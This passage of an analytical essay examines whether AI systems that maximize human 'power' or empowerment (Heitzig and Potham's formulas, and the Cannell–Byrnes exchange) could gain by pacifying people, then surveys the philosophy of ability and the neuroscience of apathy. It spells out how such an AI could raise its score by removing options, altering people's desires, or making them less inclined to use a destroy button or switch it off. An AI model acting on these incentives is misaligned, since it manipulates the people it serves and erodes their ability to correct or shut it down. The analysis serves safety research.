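In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham keep power from going below zero by requiring every state of the world, including the present one, to fulfil at least one possible goal. The table has negative figures because it follows a simpler example of theirs, in which only final outcomes count as goals. If Ana's starting state counted too, the three figures for β would be 2.28, 0.93 and 0.32 bits, so her power would still fall a long way.

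A new goal describes contentment best. A habit describes apathy more accurately than a low β does, because a person with β at zero would turn up at the station as often as she stayed in bed, and Ana never turns up. Fixation could be described as either a new goal or a habit, depending on whether a wish to travel would have to compete with Ana's craving for rest.

When apathy counts as a loss in the model, the AI has a reason to undo it. Heitzig and Potham point out that if β can vary with a person's situation, their AI will steer towards situations where β is higher. That could mean treating Ana's apathy, which would give it a considerable advantage over an AI that maximized channel capacity.

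But the AI has an easier way to raise Ana's score, which is to remove some of her options. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would offer a person roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, to avoid overwhelming her. With ζ = 2, that is about 147 options at β = 5 but fewer than two at β = 1. If the AI can't restore Ana's motivation, it can take away two of her four options, which raises her power from −0.15 to 0.10 bits. At β = 0, the best number of options is one. A rule that is reasonable for people who are confused by too many options therefore gives the AI a reason to remove options from people who are listless. The description based on habit doesn't have this effect, because under its formula an extra option never lowers the score.

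The AI can't tell which description is right just by watching Ana. A woman who rests all day may want to rest and be good at it, or she may want to see her friends and be unable to get going. To tell these apart, the AI needs some idea of what she wants, but Heitzig and Potham designed it to form no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It could listen to what she says, but a contented Ana would tell it that all is well. The model also has no separate parameter for the strength of a desire. In the standard formula, halving the strength of a wish has the same effect on behaviour as halving β. Since Heitzig and Potham give every goal the same value, their AI can represent a faint wish only as poor rationality.

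In 2025, Heitzig and Potham called for independent attempts to break the approach and warned that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models that lead to wishful thinking, particularly about β and habits. For example, an AI that had pacified Ana would score 2 bits if it modeled her as having changed her mind, but 0 if it modeled her as acting entirely out of habit.

The 2026 paper also warns about the choice of possible goals, since splitting one goal into many variants distorts the sum. If the AI's list included forty ways of resting, each certain to succeed, along with one way each of studying, seeing friends and travelling, Ana would have log₂ 43 = 5.43 bits. Closing every option but rest would leave her with log₂ 40 = 5.32, a loss of only about 0.1 bits, so the measure would do little to protect even the doors.

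### What an AI could gain from people who want less

Heitzig and Potham don't draw the conclusions that follow, but they can be inferred from the formulas.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI might assist its current user while treating human power as a constraint. An action would be permissible only if it left long-term human power at least as high, on average, as it would be if power stayed at today's level forever. If the AI's model treats contentment as a new goal, pacifying Ana lowers nobody's power, so the constraint permits it. The assistance part of the design may even encourage pacifying her if the AI judges its success by the wishes people end up with, because a user with one easy wish is the easiest to satisfy.

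The limit allows some pacification even when the damage shows up in the model, because it applies to a total and the AI can offset a loss with gains elsewhere. If Ana had 13 reliable options instead of four, and habit made her rest on half of all days, her power would be log₂(1 + 12 × 0.5²) = 2 bits, the same as on Monday. With 301 options, the AI could have her rest out of habit nine days in ten and her power would still be 2 bits.

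Gains to other people can also offset one person's loss. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version protects a person's last either-or choice less as the number of people grows. In a population of 1,000 with 2 bits each, Ana could lose all of hers and the total would recover if everybody else gained about 0.004 bits, which a slightly better bus service might provide.

An AI could instead consider what people actually want, which Heitzig and Potham suggest as a middle way between their approach and AIs that try to learn a person's goals. The AI would start out ignorant of people's goals, form beliefs about them by watching, and replace the plain sum in the formula with an average weighted by how likely each goal was. This would make it more useful, since it could concentrate on the train service if Ana loved to travel. But it would also bring back the problem of Berlin's slave, because a goal would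 count for less once the person seemed to have stopped wanting it.

Suppose that Ana is certain to succeed if she wants to rest, and succeeds 90% of the time if she wants to study, 80% if she wants to see friends and 50% if she wants to travel. On Monday she is equally likely to want any of them. With ζ = 2, and multiplying the average by four to keep the earlier scale, the possible results are:

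| What the AI does | Weighted sum | Ana's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.25 = 2.70 | 1.43 |
| Fixes the trains, so that travel succeeds 90% of the time | 1 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 3.26 | 1.70 |
| Changes Ana so that she wants only to rest | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 |

Changing Ana raises the AI's score twice as much as fixing the trains does, whereas under the plain sum it would not have raised the score at all. The AI could avoid this incentive by scoring Tuesday with Monday's weights, but Heitzig and Potham intend the weights to change as the AI learns. This makes sense because people change their minds, and an AI that kept its weights from a few years ago would go on improving the trains for someone who now cares about gardening instead.

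Some options are also safe to give people only if they don't use them. Heitzig and Potham's example is an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. Each working button adds 1 bit to a person's power. But much of her power comes from the AI's help, which she loses permanently if she destroys it. For most settings, the AI enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, leaving the latter working only if she is very unlikely to press it. In their numerical example, a person has 100 bits with the AI's help and 90 without it. If she pauses the AI on 5% of occasions, their approximation implies that the AI will leave the destroy button working only if her chance of pressing it is below about 0.1% per step.

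The formula counts the button as an added option by imagining a person who wants to press it, but weights the resulting loss by how likely the real person is to press it. It therefore scores a destroy button highest when its owner would never use it. Heitzig and Potham treat the chance of pressing as fixed. If an AI could lower that chance by making people less inclined to switch it off, it could give them the button and gain the extra bit without risk. Similarly, they say the AI would provide the means for people to harm themselves only if it believed they almost certainly wouldn't. Someone who never starts anything would meet that condition for any tool.

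So an AI that cares only about people's options might have a reason to pacify them, at least when using some of those options would reduce their power. But this reason is limited, because removing a few specific inclinations would usually be enough. If the AI made Ana listless in general, the loss from other options she let lapse might outweigh the gain.

### Would an empowering AI make people want only power?

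Having children is another choice that closes off options. Myers and colleagues say that a family with a new baby can go to fewer places on holiday, but that nobody wants an AI to discourage families from having children for that reason. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies, Byrnes treats this kind of conflict between what people want and what keeps their options open as a reason to reject empowerment as a goal. Cannell thinks the conflict is manageable.

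Cannell argues for empowering people on the grounds that power serves nearly any long-term goal. Byrnes separates the means, which he labels P for power, from the ends, T, which include truth, beauty, friendship and fun. People gather P so they can use it to pursue T. An AI that wanted them to have as much P as possible would prefer that they not use it up, and that they not want to.

Du and colleagues had already seen a small version of this problem. When they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the spacecraft hovering, because stability earned a high score and landing counted for too little. Unlike the AI Byrnes has in mind, the copilot had no access to the player's desires.

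Cannell pictures two stages. The AI first makes people far more capable, and they then use their new power as they please. Byrnes thinks this would be a fine outcome but doubts that the AI would allow it. While still in charge of improving people's minds, the AI would foresee them using up their power on T, and it could replace their desire for T with a desire for P. In his example, if a future system of automatic contracts managed cooperation better than trust between friends does, an AI very good at maximizing power might introduce the contracts and remove people's capacity for friendship. They might be more empowered, but Byrnes still wouldn't want it.

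One of Cannell's replies was to give the goal a date. If an AI were built to maximize people's empowerment in 2048, its goal wouldn't depend on how they used their power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the problem he had described. But a date does little to protect Ana. If the AI measures empowerment as channel capacity, making her listless doesn't change her score in 2048 as long as the AI keeps her options from lapsing, and after 2048 it has no reason to look after her at all.

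Cannell also argued that the AI would replace people's desires only if its designers had left out two things. The first is a learned model of what people enjoy in the short term, used alongside empowerment, which covers the long term. The second is a conservative definition of identity, so that the AI can't change the people it serves very much and still count them as the same people. Without such a limit, Cannell pointed out, an AI could absorb humanity into itself and then empower humanity by empowering itself.

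These additions are sensible, but they aren't part of the formula for channel capacity or for goal-conditioned power. The model of short-term enjoyment might make matters worse for Ana, since she rests contentedly and enjoys herself all day. The limit on changing people would protect her, and Cannell says that any successful scheme needs such a limit. If so, the designers have to decide which changes to a person's desires are too large, and they can't work that out from a measure of her power.

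## Whether an option is still open to someone who cannot want it

According to premise 2 of the objection, an AI can change Ana's desires without changing what she would achieve if she tried. An option-based target measures what she is able to do by what she would achieve if she tried, but the two may differ. It's odd to say that Ana can visit her friends if nothing would ever get her to try. If she has lost that ability, a target that measured ability properly would register the loss.

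### Lehrer's red sweets

Philosophers call the view behind such targets the conditional analysis of ability. In its simplest form, a person can do X if and only if she would do X if she tried. G. E. Moore's 1912 version uses "chose" instead of "tried", and other philosophers have considered "intended" and "wanted". Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, explains that many settled on "tried" because the other verbs bring in debatable theories of action. For example, an analysis based on intending has trouble with anything people do without an intention.

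The conditional analysis explains how people can be able to do things they will almost certainly never do. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2023) gives the example of Sylvia, a professor in the middle of a talk. She is extremely unlikely to take off her shoes and walk out, but she is clearly able to, because she would succeed if she tried. The chance that she will leave is therefore the wrong measure of her ability. Likewise, Ana can still go to the coast even if the chance that she'll go is close to zero.

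The best-known counterexample comes from Keith Lehrer's *Cans without Ifs* (1968). Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't make that choice, so he argues that he is unable to touch one. Susan Wolf describes a woman who would scream if she chose to, but is so frightened by her attacker that she can't even consider it. Both people have a volitional incapacity, which means they can't bring themselves to do something they would succeed in if they tried. Apathetic Ana, who wants to see her friends but never sets out, seems to have one too.

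Kittle objects that the obvious repair, requiring that the person also be able to try, makes the analysis circular. On most versions, trying to do something is just acting with that aim, so asking whether someone can try is asking whether she can act, which the analysis is supposed to explain. Kearl and Wallace likewise find that the best recent versions rely on the ability to perform basic actions without explaining it.

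Mandelkern describes another repair, which he and two colleagues proposed in 2017. It considers only attempts at actions that are "practically available", which usually means that the person could reasonably decide on them. Taking a red sweet would not be practically available to someone too phobic even to consider it. But as Kittle points out, people can have phobias without knowing it. A man might reasonably decide to take the sweet and only then discover that he can't. Apathetic Ana could be in the same position every morning, since she has good reasons to see her friends and may well conclude that she should go.

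### Able to scream, but not to bring oneself to scream?

Kadri Vihvelin defends the conditional analysis by denying that Wolf's frightened woman is unable to scream. The woman knows how to scream and "she doesn't have laryngitis", but she can't bring herself to do it. According to Vihvelin, people who find the counterexample convincing have confused being unable to bring oneself to scream with being unable to scream. If Vihvelin is right, premise 2 holds even for apathy, because Ana is able to see her friends and merely can't bring herself to.

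In *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that this defence faces a dilemma. Suppose first that bringing oneself to act means acting on a choice reached by deliberation. Terror might stop the woman from deliberating but leave her able to scream on impulse, so she could scream even though she couldn't bring herself to. But the conditional analysis must then be about deliberate choices as well, and this makes it false in other cases. For example, you may be able to catch a cricket ball that a friend throws at you as you come through her front door, even though you would miss it if you stopped to deliberate.

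Bringing oneself to act might instead require only the simple kind of choice that is part of every action, which avoids the problem with the cricket ball. But someone who can't make even that choice has no way left to perform the action, and it's hard to see in what sense she is able to perform it. Vihvelin's defenders could insist that she can scream but can't bring herself to. However, they would say she can't bring herself to scream because she has no way to do it, and that is an equally good reason to say she can't scream.

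Whether Ana still has the option of seeing her friends depends largely on what the AI took away. Suppose she no longer makes plans, but would go along if a friend turned up and handed her a coat. She has lost one way of seeing her friends, but she still has the option. If she couldn't make the simple choice to put the coat on, the option is gone, even if she is physically able to walk.

Southwood and Gilabert mention another way to save the conditional analysis, by applying it only when the person has no relevant volitional incapacity. But a designer who accepted that restriction couldn't use the analysis to show that apathetic Ana still has four options.

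### Giving up and being unable

The political philosopher David Estlund also separates ability from motivation, but he does so to ask whether justice can demand things that people can't bring themselves to do. One of his examples in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) is Bill, who is too lazy to take his rubbish all the way to the kerb. Few of us would excuse Bill as unable to do it. Estlund suggests that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed provided she tried and didn't give up. Bill would reach the kerb if he kept walking, so he can take his rubbish there.

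Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, replies that it matters how someone gives up. Danny starts a book and drops it after a week because he can't be bothered. Claudia works on hers for a year before giving up out of despair and lack of confidence. She starts again with a new idea, and the same thing happens several more times. Her prose is impeccable, but Wiens thinks she can't write a book. On his account, a person can do something only if she would tend to succeed after repeated attempts in good faith. Danny may pass that test, since he has never made such an attempt, but Claudia fails it.

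Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, answers with the case of Tal, a lawyer who gives up his practice to write a book. He works hard at it for months, then realizes he wants to be a lawyer and reluctantly goes back. Tal tried in good faith and didn't finish, but it would be strange to call him unable to write a book when he simply decided not to. Wiens (2016), in *Rejoinder to Estlund*, accepts that Tal may be able to write a book, but argues that he differs from Claudia in what he prefers. Tal would rather practise law, while Claudia, when she thinks calmly, still believes writing a book is the best thing she could do with her life, and can't keep going.

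The difference between Tal and Claudia resembles the difference between contentment and apathy. Contented Ana would rather rest, much as Tal would rather practise law, although an AI changed her mind and Tal changed his own. Apathetic Ana still prefers to see her friends but can't bring herself to do it. So even Wiens, who is more willing than Estlund to conclude that someone is unable to do something, gives no reason to think that contented Ana has lost an option.

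For apathy, Wiens's argument seems stronger than Estlund's, because part of Estlund's case doesn't apply to Ana. Estlund relies heavily on moral examples. Janna keeps her money out of apartheid South Africa until the losses reach tens of thousands of dollars, and then gives in. If that showed she was unable to hold out, she would have had no duty to, since nobody has a duty to do what she can't. By the same reasoning, justice couldn't forbid cruelty if people had strong cruel impulses and gave in to them only after an earnest struggle. Wiens replies that we could just as well decide first whether Janna is able to hold out, and then use that to decide whether she has a duty to.

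The question here is whether an AI has taken something from Ana, not whether she has a duty to visit her friends. A theory of justice has good reason to adopt a generous definition of ability, because it stops lazy people from excusing themselves. But if we used the same definition when designing an AI, the AI could remove Ana's motive to visit her friends and still count as having taken nothing from her.

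Estlund also limits his claim, setting aside addictions, extreme phobias and obsessions. He gives the example of climbing a very tall ladder. Most people reach a rung beyond which they won't go without a good reason, but he thinks they are still able to climb past it. Higher up, fear may stop them from thinking straight, and then they may really be unable to climb. He counts lethargy as an ordinary motive that doesn't remove ability. On his view, Ana keeps all her options if she has only become lazy, but she may have lost three of them if she can no longer turn a decision into a movement.

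### Which of Ana's options survive?

Ana's apathy has an everyday version. In *On Not Getting Out of Bed*, Asarnow describes intending to get up when the alarm goes off, hearing it, forming the intention to get up now, and staying in bed for a while anyway. He calls this execution failure. Because of such cases, the choice of verb in the conditional analysis can matter a great deal. If Ana's apathy is a permanent execution failure, she would stay at home even if she intended to go out. "She would go if she intended to" is then false, but "she would go if she tried" may be true, since trying already involves starting to act.

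One bad morning doesn't remove an ability, because most abilities are fallible, as Storrs-Fox (2025) explains in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*. A golfer can miss a short putt that she was able to hole. If Ana failed to get going one day in ten, she would still be able to visit her friends, just less reliably than before. If she failed every day for a year, whatever was at stake, it would be hard to say she still had the ability. Of the three conditions, apathy can most plausibly be said to take options away, but only when it is severe.

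One way to find out how severe it is is to raise the stakes. *Abilities despite phobias?*, a 2024 post on a philosophy blog, recalls an experiment at the end of which the blogger was told to cut off a grasshopper's head. The blogger sweated, shook and couldn't do it, but would almost certainly have done it to save their family from a killer. The post concludes that the blogger had the ability all along, but also a strong aversion. It suggests that many phobias work this way, though the blogger is unsure about the most extreme ones. Whether an apathetic Ana would get up if the house were on fire is an empirical question that patients who have lost their drive can help answer.

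The same post contains an argument that supports premise 2 in the case of contentment. If someone doesn't touch a spider because she strongly wants not to, then touching it must have been one of her options. If there were no spider in the room, nobody would cite her desires to explain why she didn't touch one. Contented Ana stays at home because she likes it there, which suggests that going to the coast is still an option for her. The argument doesn't extend to apathetic Ana, because she has no desire to stay at home that could explain why she does.

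Contentment also lacks the feature that makes Lehrer's example persuasive, because it doesn't block Ana from a choice she has reason to make. She would go if she tried, intended to, or wanted to, though it may be certain that she will never want to. Southwood and Gilabert tentatively suggest that being incapable of a choice might mean being robustly disposed not to make it, which could well describe contented Ana. But it could also describe a great many people who have lost nothing. Estlund remarks that the laws of nature might guarantee that he will never care at all about drinking Mountain Dew, which doesn't show that he can't drink it.

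Fixation is harder to place. It can resemble a strong preference or a compulsion, depending on how much control Ana has left. Mayr and Vetter (2023) argue in *Adaptive abilities* that having an ability takes more than the power to produce the right movements. A person also needs powers to monitor how she is doing, hold back impulses, compare the importance of her goals, reconsider, and interrupt what she is doing. These powers have to govern her movements, so that she can adapt both how she does something and whether she does it at all. An extremely compulsive birdwatcher has only the first half of this control. He may be very flexible in how he looks for birds, but he'll look for them even in a desert where there are none.

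Mayr and Vetter's account applies naturally to Ana, although they don't discuss people who can't bring themselves to act. If her craving for rest is merely strong, she has kept her options, because she can still compare resting with travelling and would get up if the roof began to leak. If the craving keeps her resting no matter what she concludes, her powers to compare and reconsider no longer affect whether she goes anywhere. On this account she has then lost the ability to travel, even though her legs and her savings are as good as before. Since ability comes in degrees on their view, many fixations will fall somewhere between these two cases.

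An AI could also harm Ana without pushing her that far. Storrs-Fox distinguishes between being unable to do otherwise and being "impelled". In his example, a seizure slightly weakens Adelle's control over her arm, creating a small risk that she will hit Ed with a crowbar, and she does hit him. She isn't responsible, even though she was able to avoid it. Storrs-Fox proposes that an action is impelled when it doesn't manifest what the person cares about. A fixated Ana who loves her friends and keeps giving in to her craving may therefore be impelled to stay in bed on days when she could have got up. Even an accurate measure of ability would not detect this. Contented Ana isn't impelled by this definition, because resting is what she now cares about.

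### Could she come to want it?

An AI designer could count an option as open only if the person could come to want it. This would explain why people keep an option after an ordinary change of taste but lose it when they permanently lose the motivation to use it. But which options count depends on what changes to the person the rule allows.

If the rule allows any physically possible change, it excludes almost nothing. The AI that removed Ana's wish to travel could restore it with another brain intervention, and she could come to want anything else the same way. The AI would therefore get the highest possible score even if it left her as she is.

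Requiring that the change might happen by itself doesn't help much. Roderick Chisholm proposed a similar condition in the 1960s, and Kittle tests it with an example. At one o'clock, a woman called Kasumi is deciding between a bike ride and a novel. She doesn't know there is a 0.01% chance that somebody will ring at 1:05 to say she has won a car, which she could claim by confirming a few details. Nobody rings. It was possible for her to try to claim the car at 1:06, and she would have succeeded if she had tried, but claiming it was never in her power. Similarly, a 0.01% chance that Ana's apathy will lift tomorrow morning doesn't make a trip to the coast something she can do tomorrow.

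At the other extreme, the rule could allow no change at all and count only what Ana already wants. Sylvia would then count as unable to walk out of her own talk. If the rule were taken far enough, a person's only option would be the one they actually choose.

A more reasonable version allows changes that Ana could bring about herself, for instance by thinking about her life, spending a day out as an experiment, or asking a doctor to reverse what the AI did. But she may not be motivated to do any of these things. Wiens raises this problem about a man who doesn't want to give more to charity. Some series of steps would make him want to, but if he lacks the motivation to take those steps, it's unclear whether he has even an indirect ability to give more. Apathetic Ana might want to see a doctor but never make the appointment, while contented Ana could easily make the appointment but has no reason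 to think anything is wrong.

The rule could also allow for outside encouragement. *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), which finds Estlund's conditional account too permissive, proposes roughly that an action is feasible if some incentive would make the person likely to perform it successfully. Fixated Ana might pass this test easily. Someone could offer her a month of undisturbed rest for one day at the coast. A stronger craving would make the offer more effective, unless it were so compulsive that she couldn't leave her bed even to get more rest. Contented Ana would pass if she could still worry about a sick friend. If nothing could worry or tempt her, no incentive would work, and the test would detect a loss that the simple conditional analysis misses.

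That is an improvement, but an AI could get around it simply by leaving Ana responsive to one incentive and making sure she never encountered it. For example, she might be willing to leave the house if a friend were seriously ill, and the AI could keep all her friends healthy or not tell her when they fell ill. All four options would then count as open, but she would go on resting.

The rule also treats some motives as limits on a person's options even though nobody should want an AI to weaken them. Perhaps no offer could make a devoted mother want to abandon her children. If that means she lacks an option, an AI could raise her score by making her less devoted. Her devotion may be as fixed as Ana's contentment. The relevant difference between the two women seems to be how they acquired their motives, which the rule doesn't take into account.

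Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on how the designers define the target. If they score what Ana would succeed at if she tried, the premise holds for all three conditions as long as trying would still lead to success, but the score overstates what she can do when her apathy or fixation is severe. If they score what she is able to do, the premise fails in those severe cases, and the AI has a reason not to cause them. The premise still holds for most forms of contentment, so even an accurate measure of ability wouldn't stop a happiness-maximizing AI from leaving Ana to rest contentedly.

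## Evidence from people and animals that lose drive but keep ability

The case of Ana assumes that an AI could take away a person's drive and leave her abilities, and perhaps her pleasure, as they were. Some neurological patients come close to this. In the early 1980s, Dominique Laplane and colleagues in Paris described two people who did almost nothing unless somebody told them to. One had fallen ill after a wasp sting and the other after carbon monoxide poisoning. Both seemed to have damage in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select and start actions. Neurologists now call the condition auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia or athymhormia. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues (1989) reported eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellect.

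### What patients do alone and when prompted

Habib (2004) retells several cases in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*. In one, a 19-year-old woman in Corsica sat down on a bench in her village square one morning to rest before going home. She was still there after sunset. On another day, her parents found her badly sunburned on a beach, where she had lain down in the shade of an umbrella and stayed put as the shade moved away.

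Two of Habib's own patients had suffered small strokes in the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. One, a retired police officer, never asked for food, even after more than a day without any. The other, a professor, used to start work at three in the morning, but after his strokes he had to force himself out of bed. He still did some teaching out of routine and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. In seven years of appointments, he never opened the conversation. He sat in silence until the first question, then answered it briefly and well. When asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always replied that he'd had no thoughts.

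Prompting makes a large difference to these patients. The doctors who treated the young woman wrote that their patients always carried out an activity correctly once an outside demand was strong enough to start it. But the activity tended to stop when the prompting did. Another patient, a former travelling salesman, got up and dressed each morning when someone encouraged him, then went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day. Habib adds that prompting sometimes fails altogether. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (2019), follow-up studies have found little recovery in the ability to start things unprompted.

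The patients did well on most tests. The professor had an intact memory, normal concentration and a high level of intellectual functioning. But he did very badly on a test that requires working out an unstated rule for sorting cards, and hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts. The police officer also had some trouble with it. So their abilities weren't quite intact, and organizing a day without instructions may call on a skill similar to the one they had trouble with. Still, poor reasoning doesn't seem to explain the inertia. The salesman's strokes had also damaged his memory and abstract reasoning, and although both recovered over the following year, he remained as inert as before.

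None of these three men seemed distressed or reported sadness, and the professor never even seemed bored. This makes them look like contented Ana, but they don't seem to have been happy either. The police officer ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites, and the professor said he ate only on principle. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, a review of such conditions, describes some patients who talk about their plans and goals but lack the drive to start. Apathetic Ana, who still wants to see her friends, is more like them.

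The cases also bear on whether these people still have their options, since high stakes didn't always get them to act. The young woman on the beach had a good reason to move but didn't, though a word from her parents probably would have been enough. Hunger didn't get the police officer to act either. We would conclude that they had lost a great deal of ability if we judged by what they did when it mattered to them, but very little if we judged by what they did when asked.

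### Squeezing for money and squeezing on request

An experiment on grip strength shows the same contrast under controlled conditions. In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007) found that healthy people squeeze harder when more money is at stake, even when they can't report the amount. In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) then tested 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication. Parkinson's reduces dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and often causes apathy too.

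Each participant did two tasks with a hand grip. In one, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, the amount of money they could win depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers measured how well the participants' skin conducted electricity, which changes with emotional arousal.

The two groups responded similarly to instructions and had similar skin responses to the sums of money. But the patients with auto-activation deficit, unlike those with Parkinson's, squeezed equally hard for large and small sums. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage had disconnected movement from the evaluation of rewards.

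Thirteen patients is a small group, so a modest difference in how they followed instructions could have gone unnoticed. They were compared with other patients instead of healthy people. Skin conductance measures arousal, and someone can be aroused by a reward without enjoying it or consciously wanting it.

Still, the result matters for how an AI would estimate what people can do. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power depends on how well a person would pursue each goal if she had it. An AI might find nothing wrong with Ana if it made this estimate by giving her instructions, but it could find a severe loss if it offered her rewards instead. The incentives account of feasibility, which tests whether some incentive would make a person likely to act, would also show a loss if no sum of money got her to act, even though a simple request might.

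### Restoring drive with dopamine

Doctors can sometimes reverse a loss of drive. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes in the basal ganglia. KD recovered physically within days, and his IQ was normal. But he lost his job and then didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, yet after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He wasn't depressed, and he showed little concern about the change.

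Adam and colleagues tested KD with a game in which he moved his eyes to a target when a light turned green. The sooner he moved after green, the more money he won, but moving too early brought a small fine. The best strategy was therefore to anticipate the green light. Healthy volunteers responded early on 42% of trials and KD on 8%. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, he began to anticipate more, and he responded early on 43% of the last hundred trials.

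In a second game, only targets on one side paid money. Healthy volunteers moved their eyes to the paying side 13 milliseconds faster on average. KD's difference was 1 millisecond before treatment and 27 after one dose. The difference was no longer significant after he spent four weeks off the drug, so practice can't easily explain the increase. Later he took ropinirole, which acts on dopamine receptors directly. He became more talkative and more interested in events around him, and he found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, within the normal range.

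That case involves only one patient, and he and his doctors knew what he was taking. Better evidence comes from people with Parkinson's who became apathetic after surgery to stimulate part of the brain. Thobois and colleagues (2013), in *Parkinsonian apathy responds to dopaminergic stimulation of D2/D3 receptors with piribedil*, randomly assigned 37 of them to 12 weeks of a similar drug or a placebo. Apathy scores fell by about 35% on the drug and 3% on the placebo.

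Apathy could come from caring less about rewards or from minding effort more. In *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017) separated the two by asking patients with damage to the basal ganglia and a nearby region whether various rewards were worth various amounts of effort. The patients were less sensitive than usual to the size of the reward but normally sensitive to effort. It therefore seems wrong to call such people lazy, if laziness means an unusual dislike of effort.

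Before KD took ropinirole, he presumably could have filled in a benefits form or looked for work, in the sense that he would have succeeded if he had tried. An AI that scored KD's options only by whether he would succeed if he tried would therefore assign almost no value to the drug, even though it got him back to work.

### Wanting, liking and electrodes

KD and the others lost drive, but it's hard to tell how much pleasure they had left. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating drive from pleasure in animals. He calls the pull of a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of getting it "liking". Rats can't report pleasure, so Berridge infers it from their faces. They lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

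Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve with food in front of them. When Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) put sugar solution directly into the mouths of such rats, the rats' faces showed the normal signs of liking it. Mice bred to make no dopamine stop eating and drinking a few weeks after birth and die unless they receive levodopa (Zhou and Palmiter, 1995, *Dopamine-Deficient Mice Are Severely Hypoactive, Adipsic, and Aphagic*). Cannon and Palmiter (2003, *Reward without Dopamine*) gave these mice a choice between sweetened and plain water. They started drinking less often than normal mice, but they still preferred the sweet water.

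Drive can also increase without an increase in liking. Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. The mice ran faster towards a sweet reward and were harder to distract on the way, but their facial reactions showed no extra liking for it.

So wanting and liking can be separated. But none of these cases combines strong, lasting pleasure with no drive to do anything else, which is what a happiness-maximizing AI would need to produce contented Ana. The dopamine-deficient mice had no drive, but their pleasure was only roughly ordinary. The human patients may have had less pleasure than before. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*, a study of patients with severe brain injuries, notes that people with auto-activation deficit usually have flattened emotions and take little pleasure in things. Wanting and liking also depend on some of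 the same brain tissue. Habib cites Berridge's view that part of the globus pallidus, the structure damaged in KD, is necessary for a normal positive reaction to a sweet taste.

The experiments that gave wireheading its name produced what this report calls fixation, which is very different from apathy. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. With the electrode in certain places, the rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one hour a day to press a lever for food or a lever for stimulation, and some starved because they spent the hour on stimulation. These rats had plenty of drive, though they had lost interest in almost everything except stimulation.

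The rats may not have enjoyed the stimulation. Some electrodes make a rat eat as soon as the current goes on. Berridge and Valenstein (1991) tested whether this was because food tasted better, and found that the rats' facial reactions to sugar showed no more liking than before, and if anything more disgust. In at least one comparable human case, a woman with an electrode implanted for chronic pain found that it also gave her erotic sensations (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986). At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

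Raising someone's mood doesn't necessarily make them passive either. People in a manic episode are often elated and full of plans. Habib mentions that electrical stimulation near the lower part of the globus pallidus can trigger bouts of mania that last for days.

This makes the brain change in Ana's case harder to achieve than it sounds. A crude attempt to make her blissful might well leave her craving more stimulation, and improving her mood might make her more eager to go to the station. To make Ana rest happily all day, an AI would probably have to raise her pleasure and separately lower her drive.

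An AI aiming at happiness might not bother with the second step. If it can make Ana happy whatever she does, her trips to the coast don't interfere with its goal. But wants often go unmet, which can make people unhappy. Someone who longs to travel may be miserable when the trains are cancelled, and someone who longs for company may be lonely. Removing such wants might therefore raise Ana's average happiness slightly, which would be reason enough for the AI to do it.

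### Does depression remove abilities or only desires?

Auto-activation deficit is rare, and depression is a far more common way to lose drive. Gorman (2020) reports in *Depression's Threat to Self-Governance* that some form of depression affects an estimated 5% of people worldwide. Philosophers disagree about whether depression impairs people's agency or only changes what they want.

Gorman argues that depression involves more than the loss of certain desires, which is the simplest view of it. On that view, nothing would stop a depressed person from going to work if she wanted to, but she no longer wants to. Gorman's example is Laura, a librarian who loves her job, her books and her friends. During a severe depression she can't get out of bed. She still cares about going to work and wants that care to move her, but no desire to get up and go appears. Gorman calls this a volitional gap. It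 explains why Laura is so distressed, since she deeply wants to be motivated and isn't.

Gorman finds no sign that Laura has a very strong desire to do nothing that defeats her wish to go to work. A person who wants to lie in bed normally sees something good in it, thinks about it with some longing, or enjoys it, and Laura does none of these things. This distinguishes her from a lazy woman who skips work because staying in bed is nicer.

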